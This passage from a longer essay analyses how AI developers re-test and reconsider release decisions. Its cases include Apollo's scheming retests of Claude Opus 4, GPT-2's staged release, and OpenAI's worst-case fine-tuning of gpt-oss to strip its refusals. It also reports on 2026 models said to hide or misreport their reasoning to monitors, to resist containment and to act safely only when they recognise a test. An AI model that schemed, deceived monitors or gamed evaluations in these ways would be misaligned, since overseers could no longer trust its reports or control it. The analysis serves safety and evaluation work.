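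Apollo Research later ran its tests on the released model, and its *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares the results with those from the early snapshot. The comparison used seven tasks, each in two settings. In the first setting, Apollo gave the model a goal without urging it on, or in one task gave it no goal. The released model schemed about half as often as the early snapshot overall, less on five tasks and more on one. In the second setting, Apollo told the model that only the goal mattered. The released model schemed less on four tasks and more on three, and the overall rate did not change significantly.

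The improvement in the first setting looks like a real fix. Random variation is unlikely to explain it, because the confidence intervals for the two versions did not overlap. Anthropic had also changed the training for a specific reason before Apollo's retest. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) states that Apollo never gave the company the full details of the tests, so Anthropic could hardly have trained the model to pass them. Anthropic did create a few dozen training prompts with the tool behind its own behavioural tests, but saw no appreciable change even in the behaviours those prompts targeted.

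The lack of change in the second setting is harder to explain. If Anthropic had fixed the model's tendency to obey system prompts too readily, one might expect the most insistent prompts to show the largest improvement. One possible reason is that the goals were often harmless, such as promoting renewable energy, so training against harmful instructions did not apply to them. Whatever the reason, the fix was partial. Even in the first setting, the released model schemed more than any Claude Sonnet model Apollo tested, so Anthropic's description of "roughly in line" was too favorable on this measure.

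Apollo has since become less sure of its original advice. Its tests don't separate a model's ability to scheme from its inclination to do so, and the scenarios are too artificial to show how the model would behave in real use. Apollo now thinks it should have recommended finding the cause and doing more safety training before deployment. Anthropic had done much of this by the time of release, but Apollo didn't check the result until afterwards.

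Apollo's comparison was informative partly because it repeated whole tasks, not just the runs that had gone badly. For one model in the table, one prompt in ten draws a harmful answer 20% of the time. If its developer makes a change that has no effect and then retests only the prompts that failed, 80% will pass. A partial repair also makes a lucky pass more likely. Cutting the rate of harmful answers from 4% to 2% raises the chance of passing at least one of ten batches from 2% to 40%.

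After releasing Opus 4, Anthropic ran new and improved evaluations of it, which mostly agreed with the system card. The most worrying new result was that Opus 4 tended to challenge simulated users' serious delusions at first, but became affirming if the user kept insisting over a long conversation. A lighter check before release had looked encouraging, largely because the model did well early in such conversations. Repeating that check would probably have given encouraging results again, because the problem only appeared in longer conversations.

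### Re-runs in the system cards of 2026

Developers now routinely test several snapshots of a model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of how it checked whether that model was hiding its abilities. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from a mixture of snapshots, including two partly trained ones and the final version. Such a mixture can reveal a problem that arises during training, but it gives a less precise estimate for the released model than 1,000 transcripts from that model alone.

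In a correction to the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic explains that it re-ran some test problems because their answers had leaked online. With the leaks blocked, the model still solved 8 of the 11 affected problems. All 11 had counted as correct before, so luck could not raise the score in the re-run, although random variation may account for some of the three lost answers.

Readers can interpret a re-run only if they know which version of the test produced each score. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model. The card had described a change in how one benchmark was graded, but the published scores came from runs without that change.

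Some fixes change the product but not the model. Anthropic reports that it largely dealt with child-safety weaknesses in Mythos 5 by updating the system prompt on its own website, claude.ai, and planned to address them in the training of later models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, describes a similar fix for Opus 4.8, which had become worse in some mental-health conversations, for example by suggesting supposedly safer methods of self-harm. Anthropic strengthened the system prompt, which reduced the problem on claude.ai. But the failures had appeared mainly when the model ran without a system prompt, as it can for outside software developers. If the model passes a safety evaluation on claude.ai, that is weak evidence of how it behaves for those developers, because the new prompt doesn't apply to their use.

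Many tests can also miss the same problem. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test that model before its own staff could use it as an agent. A team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel and found no coherent harmful goals. Anthropic saw the most concerning behaviours only later, while monitoring the model's internal use.

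Later evidence can make a reviewer more cautious as well as less. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", but still released the model. It attributed the increase to recent incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

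## Withheld AI models reviewed again: GPT-2, gpt-oss and the models of 2026

Besides safety tests, a developer deciding whether to release an AI model considers what rivals have published, what users would gain and whether it could stop misuse after release. All three can change after the developer withholds the model. OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and released it that November. In 2025 it twice postponed gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download, before releasing it. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both have models that many of their employees think are unsafe to release, and people are still debating what to do with them. In this section, withholding a model is a "no-go" and releasing it is a "go".

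### New information or a new draw

Approving a model's release after an earlier refusal can be correct if the developer has since repaired the model, added safeguards or learned something that outweighs the old evidence. The approval is more doubtful if the developer has only repeated its estimate or lowered its standard, or if a bad result would have led to another review.

Old evidence still counts after new evidence arrives. Suppose one study puts a model's value at −1.5, and a later study of the same model puts it at +0.5. If the two are equally precise and their errors are independent, the average is −0.5 and the answer is still "no". If the later study is r times as precise, meaning that its error variance is r times smaller, the weighted average is

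(−1.5 + 0.5r) / (1 + r),

which is positive only if r is greater than 3. A developer that wants to act on the later study needs a reason to think it is much better than the earlier one.

A developer can also apply the new review to the old version of the model. If the old version passes too, the repair doesn't explain the new answer. Unless the new test is clearly better, the likely explanation is luck or a lower standard. Apollo Research did this kind of check when it compared two versions of Claude Opus 4. It also helps to write down beforehand which results would mean "no" and what would happen next, since a review that could only end in "yes" provides no evidence.

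### GPT-2: from withholding to staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company withheld the full model because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. OpenAI released a much smaller version, called the decision an experiment, said it might be wrong, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

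MIT Technology Review reports that in May OpenAI moved from withholding the full model to "staged release". It would publish steadily larger versions and study the effects between releases, while selected research partners examined the largest ones.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the released version | Evidence that OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | On familiar topics, about half the full model's samples were reasonable |
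| May | 355 million | Misuse risk well below the full model's; many others could train a similar system |
| August | 774 million | In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles |
| November | 1.5 billion | Extremists could adapt the model for propaganda; no strong evidence of misuse so far |

In November, OpenAI released the same model it had withheld in February, and its safeguards had changed little. OpenAI had built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but acknowledged that this was too low for the detector to work alone. In August, it had estimated that a detector would probably need 99.9% accuracy or more. The difference has a large effect because people write most articles. Suppose GPT-2 wrote one article in a hundred. If a detector is right 95% of the time about both human and GPT-2 articles, only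 16% of the articles it flags are GPT-2's, compared with 91% at 99.9% accuracy.

By August, however, OpenAI had new evidence, having spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Replication changes the true value of releasing a model as well as the estimate of that value, because withholding the model prevents less harm once other people can build and publish their own.

The absence of reported misuse was weaker evidence, and OpenAI accepted that it could not know of every threat. Suppose a dangerous model had a 50% chance of attracting serious misuse within nine months, and observers would notice half of such cases. A dangerous model would then produce no reports 75% of the time, so a lack of reports would favour the model being safe by only 1.33 to 1. The evidence was weaker still for the full model, since the public had used only the smaller versions.

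Another finding made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI considered the full model's increase of 0.19 over the 774-million version, released in August, to be low. The increase over the 355-million version, released in May, was 0.84. A developer that compares each version only with the one before can approve a series of small increases that add up to a risk it would have refused at the start.

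OpenAI's stated reason for the final GPT-2 release had little to do with the model's safety. It wrote that although others had released larger models since August, it had continued with its "original staged release plan" to give the AI community a test case of the full process. A completed test case may help future developers, but it isn't evidence that this model was safe to publish. The plan dated only from May, and the February announcement had not promised to release the full model. Once a plan ends in full release, release becomes the default and someone has to find a reason to stop it.

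OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million version, could change the plan. Some of the findings were unfavourable. The results on credibility made OpenAI "generally more cautious about releasing language models", as it reported in the same post that announced a larger release. Partners at the Middlebury Institute then produced versions of GPT-2 that wrote propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI had not specified how bad a finding would have to be, so outsiders cannot tell whether any finding would have stopped further releases.

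Even so, OpenAI learned things from staged release that it could not have learned from another internal meeting. Outside researchers tested the unreleased model for bias, misuse and detectability, and the public tried the smaller versions first. Other groups also had time to prepare, and the AI company Hugging Face and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back their own large models for a time. Waiting also had a downside, since developers were already building useful products on the smaller versions, including a tool that completes code. OpenAI also found that detectors worked better when researchers trained them on text from larger models, which was a reason to make such text available.

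If releasing GPT-2 was a mistake, doing so in stages limited the harm only while the next version remained private. OpenAI could not recall a version once people had copied it, so each decision to release a version was final.

### gpt-oss: a worst-case test before an irreversible release

A language model's weights are the values of its parameters after training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can train it further. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would not release its open-weight model that month as planned. On 11 July he postponed it again for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, noting that nobody can take weights back after publication. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August.

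Developers had usually assessed open models by counting how often they refused harmful requests. This has a serious flaw, because an attacker can train the refusals away. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI instead played the attacker:

1. They rewarded the larger version of gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them.
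2. They trained it on biology problems, including expert data and laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes, and taught it to search the web while it worked.
3. They trained it separately on hacking puzzles in a simulated computer environment.
4. They compared the results with OpenAI's own o3, a closed model, and with the best open models.

The imagined attacker was skilled and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

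OpenAI measured the absolute risk against the "High" level in its safety framework. A model reaches High in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 below that level. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. In outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model with web access. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in hacking.

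The worst-case study provided new information that more refusal tests could not have. Refusal tests all assume that users will leave the model as it is, so repeating them cannot show what happens when users modify it. The study removed that shared error, but it may have overstated how much gpt-oss added to existing risks, because OpenAI didn't give the rival open models the same training.

The study did not correct other shared errors. It used OpenAI's best training methods of 2025, but attackers can apply later methods to the same weights for as long as copies exist. A developer can restrict a closed model when someone discovers a new attack, but an open model's safety margin has to cover attacks discovered after its release.

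Not all of this work resulted from the second postponement. SecureBio finished its analysis before the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 11 July, the day of Altman's announcement. OpenAI's own comparison came later, since it included Kimi K2.

OpenAI's standard for release may have shifted a little. Wallace and colleagues write that they gave more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases to "differential harm", the danger a model adds to what is already available, because a developer has few ways to intervene after an open release. They found that on most biology tests some existing open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. This comparison becomes easier to pass the longer a developer waits, because rivals keep releasing models. A test of differential harm therefore works best alongside an absolute limit, which OpenAI also had.

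OpenAI could not have responded to a High rating by adding filters around the model, because a user who holds the weights can remove them. It would have had to retrain the model, keep it closed or set aside its own standard. The study does not show that OpenAI would have abandoned the project, but it identified a result that would have been hard to reconcile with release.

### Mythos and Astra: safeguards as the thing that changed

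Anthropic at first restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that its staff tested for 24 hours before using it internally. It later offered models of this class more widely. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, its announcement of 9 November 2026, describes two products built on one underlying model. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

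Both the model and its safeguards had changed by the time of these releases, and the company still limited access to the less guarded version, so it did not simply reverse the first restriction. The important question is then whether the safeguards work, and a developer can get new evidence about that. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for ways around the filters for biological weapons. Anthropic wanted the system to find at least as much as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined, and reported in October that it had. If the filters withstand a stronger attacker than before, that is better evidence that they work than another pass against the old attacker.

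OpenAI, by contrast, found more cause for concern when it tested a model called Astra further. It had first thought that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking, and in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, it concluded that the model did. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by strengthening the safeguards for the release, so the bad result changed the conditions of release but did not lead to a final decision against it. This can be reasonable if the safeguards reduce the risk enough, but the decision then depends entirely on tests of the safeguards.

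### The models that remain withheld

The hardest cases are unresolved. On 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources on the companies' internal debates. It reported that both companies have models far more powerful than those they have released, and that these models proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

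Six days later, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace. OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that a spokesperson said could slow its releases. As of early December, these "no" decisions may or may not last.

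Additional reviews may be less informative for these models than for GPT-2 or gpt-oss. According to Mills' sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it for human monitors. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, all the tests it recognises will err in the same direction, towards release. Repairs are also harder to judge, because training a model against the test it failed may make it safer or only better at passing.

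Refusing release also doesn't settle whether the company should use the model itself. The calculations so far have given a "no" a value of zero, which leaves out any harm from unreleased models. Mills attributes a July hack of Hugging Face to such models. After the hack, OpenAI found that isolated computing environments were not enough to contain its most capable models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company had paused training and evaluation of these models and now monitors all internal uses that involve tools. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Internal use needs its own review, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the company's process for one.

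### How often developers must review

AI developers' safety frameworks, their policies for managing severe risks, often set a timetable for evaluations. Anthropic's first framework, published in 2023, required a full assessment at least every three months. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months of accumulated improvements but kept a separate trigger for large increases in computing power. It said the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones. Anthropic (2026) also reports that its latest evaluations had finished three days late.

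More frequent reviews don't increase the chance of a mistaken approval under this kind of rule, because the evaluations look for danger in models that the company is already developing or using. Since an alarm brings stricter safeguards and a clean result changes nothing, extra reviews only give the company more chances to notice a problem. Suppose each quarterly evaluation has a 50% chance of detecting a dangerous ability, and the errors are independent. Four evaluations then have a 94% chance of detecting it. Two evaluations a year do equally well if the extra preparation raises each one's chance of detection to 75%. If the quarterly evaluations all miss the same things, a smaller improvement is enough for the slower schedule to detect more.

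A very slow study can finish after the decision it was meant to inform. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests. These tests can therefore no longer show that the risk is low, but they don't establish that it is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

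The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 24 February 2026 requires a public Risk Report every three to six months. It also requires an additional discussion when the company releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significant extra risks. These rules set a minimum number of reviews but don't limit how often the company may reconsider a model it has refused to release. The FDA, by contrast, expects drug manufacturers to set a maximum number of retests in advance.

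The policy does give later reviewers some information about earlier reviews. Each Risk Report must discuss changes since the last one, including internal deployments. In some circumstances, an outside reviewer without a financial interest in Anthropic must also assess the report. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees it, has been able to request such a review. A reviewer who sees why the company decided against release last time is much less likely to consider a later approval in isolation.

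### What a lower threshold does

A developer can also change its answer by changing the standard. For the step worth −1 from the first section, the chance of a mistaken go is 15.9% at each review if the developer proceeds when its estimate is above zero. If it lowers the threshold to −0.5, an error d greater than 0.5 is enough:

P(−1 + d > −0.5) = P(d > 0.5) = 30.9%.

The chance of a mistaken approval at each review therefore almost doubles, from 16% to 31%. Over four independent reviews, the chance of at least one rises from 50% to 77%. If the threshold instead starts at zero and falls by 0.25 after each refusal, that chance is 73%.

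The partial repair in the first section, which halved the harm, also raised the chance of approval per review to 31%. Doubling the noise in the evaluation raises it to the same level. The expected harm differs among the three changes, but someone who only counts approvals could not tell them apart.

| What changes | Mistaken go, one review | Mistaken go, four reviews | Expected harm, four reviews |
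|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% | 50% | 0.50 |
| A repair halves the harm | 31% | 77% | 0.39 |
| The threshold falls to −0.5 | 31% | 77% | 0.77 |
| The noise doubles | 31% | 77% | 0.77 |

The partial repair makes a mistaken approval more likely but lowers the expected harm, while the lower threshold raises both. The last row is relevant to the zone of ambiguity. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. A developer in that position would need a stricter threshold just to keep its risk of error from rising.

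Real thresholds are written descriptions, so it is often hard to say whether a revision has lowered them. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped automatically requiring stricter safeguards for models that reached a certain level of autonomous ability. Reaching that level would instead prompt more evaluation, because the company had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind didn't need those safeguards. The change relaxed the rule, but it may have been correct.

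On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its stricter security standard had to stop. The standard already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4 under the revised standard. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. That argument may be sound, but the timing makes it hard to tell how much the wish to meet a deadline influenced it.

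In April 2026 Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. To meet it, a model would have to double the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities, not just researchers' productivity. That is probably harder, because progress also depends on computing power. The company said the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance. In May it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons so that it more closely matched the threat the company was concerned about.

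A developer shouldn't have to keep a threshold it now thinks is mistaken. But it can show how much the change matters by applying both the old and new thresholds to the next model and publishing both results. If the results agree, the revision had no effect on that decision. If only the new threshold allows the release, outsiders can judge whether the reasons for the change are strong enough to justify it. Without this comparison, a revised threshold looks much like the limit that ABS Corporation raised after its tablets had failed.

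### When rivals proceed

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy bound the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. The February 2026 version removed that unilateral commitment. Semafor reports that an executive explained the change by saying such promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

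The policy's fuller argument is that the public's risk depends on what all developers do. If the careful ones pause and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy still requires delay in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model able to transform research, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such arguments for their own models, Anthropic must match their protections or delay. Neither requirement applies when a less careful rival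 is close behind. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, likewise allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

A rival's behaviour can be a legitimate reason to change the answer, because it affects how much harm a refusal prevents. But the reasoning can also defeat itself. Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model does 3 units of harm, whether one company releases it or two do, and that each company which releases it produces 1 unit of benefit. If a company thinks there is a probability q that its rival will release one anyway, it values its own release at

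1 − 3(1 − q).

This is positive when q is above two-thirds. If two companies each put q at 70%, both calculate a value of +0.1 and release. Together they produce 2 units of benefit and 3 of harm, so everyone would have been better off if neither had released the model. Each company's forecast about the other then looks correct, because both acted on their forecasts.

The original unilateralist's curse adds to this. If four companies each review a step worth −1 four times in a year, with independent errors, the chance that at least one of them approves it is 94%. That first approval then gives the other three a reason to relax their standards. Anthropic's policy provides a partial check by requiring the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a Risk Report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision to proceed. They can ask whether the rival has already released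 a model or is only expected to.

Anthropic removed its promise to pause, but the April revision stated explicitly that it remained free to do so, and in November it did. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the companies are that close, Anthropic's duty to delay when it has a clear lead will seldom apply, so most pauses will be voluntary.

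Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that building AI is unlike rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds through their choices. The memoryless reviewer's risk is such a fixed chance, and Amodei is right that nobody has to accept it. But the odds improve only if the developer makes the model safer or the test more accurate between reviews, for example by improving security during a six-week delay.

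Anthropic's experimental wait is harder to assess. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research that improves future models. This gives evaluators, including the outside evaluators Anthropic has begun to place inside the company, time to look for problems. The wait's value depends on whether they can extend it when they find a problem.
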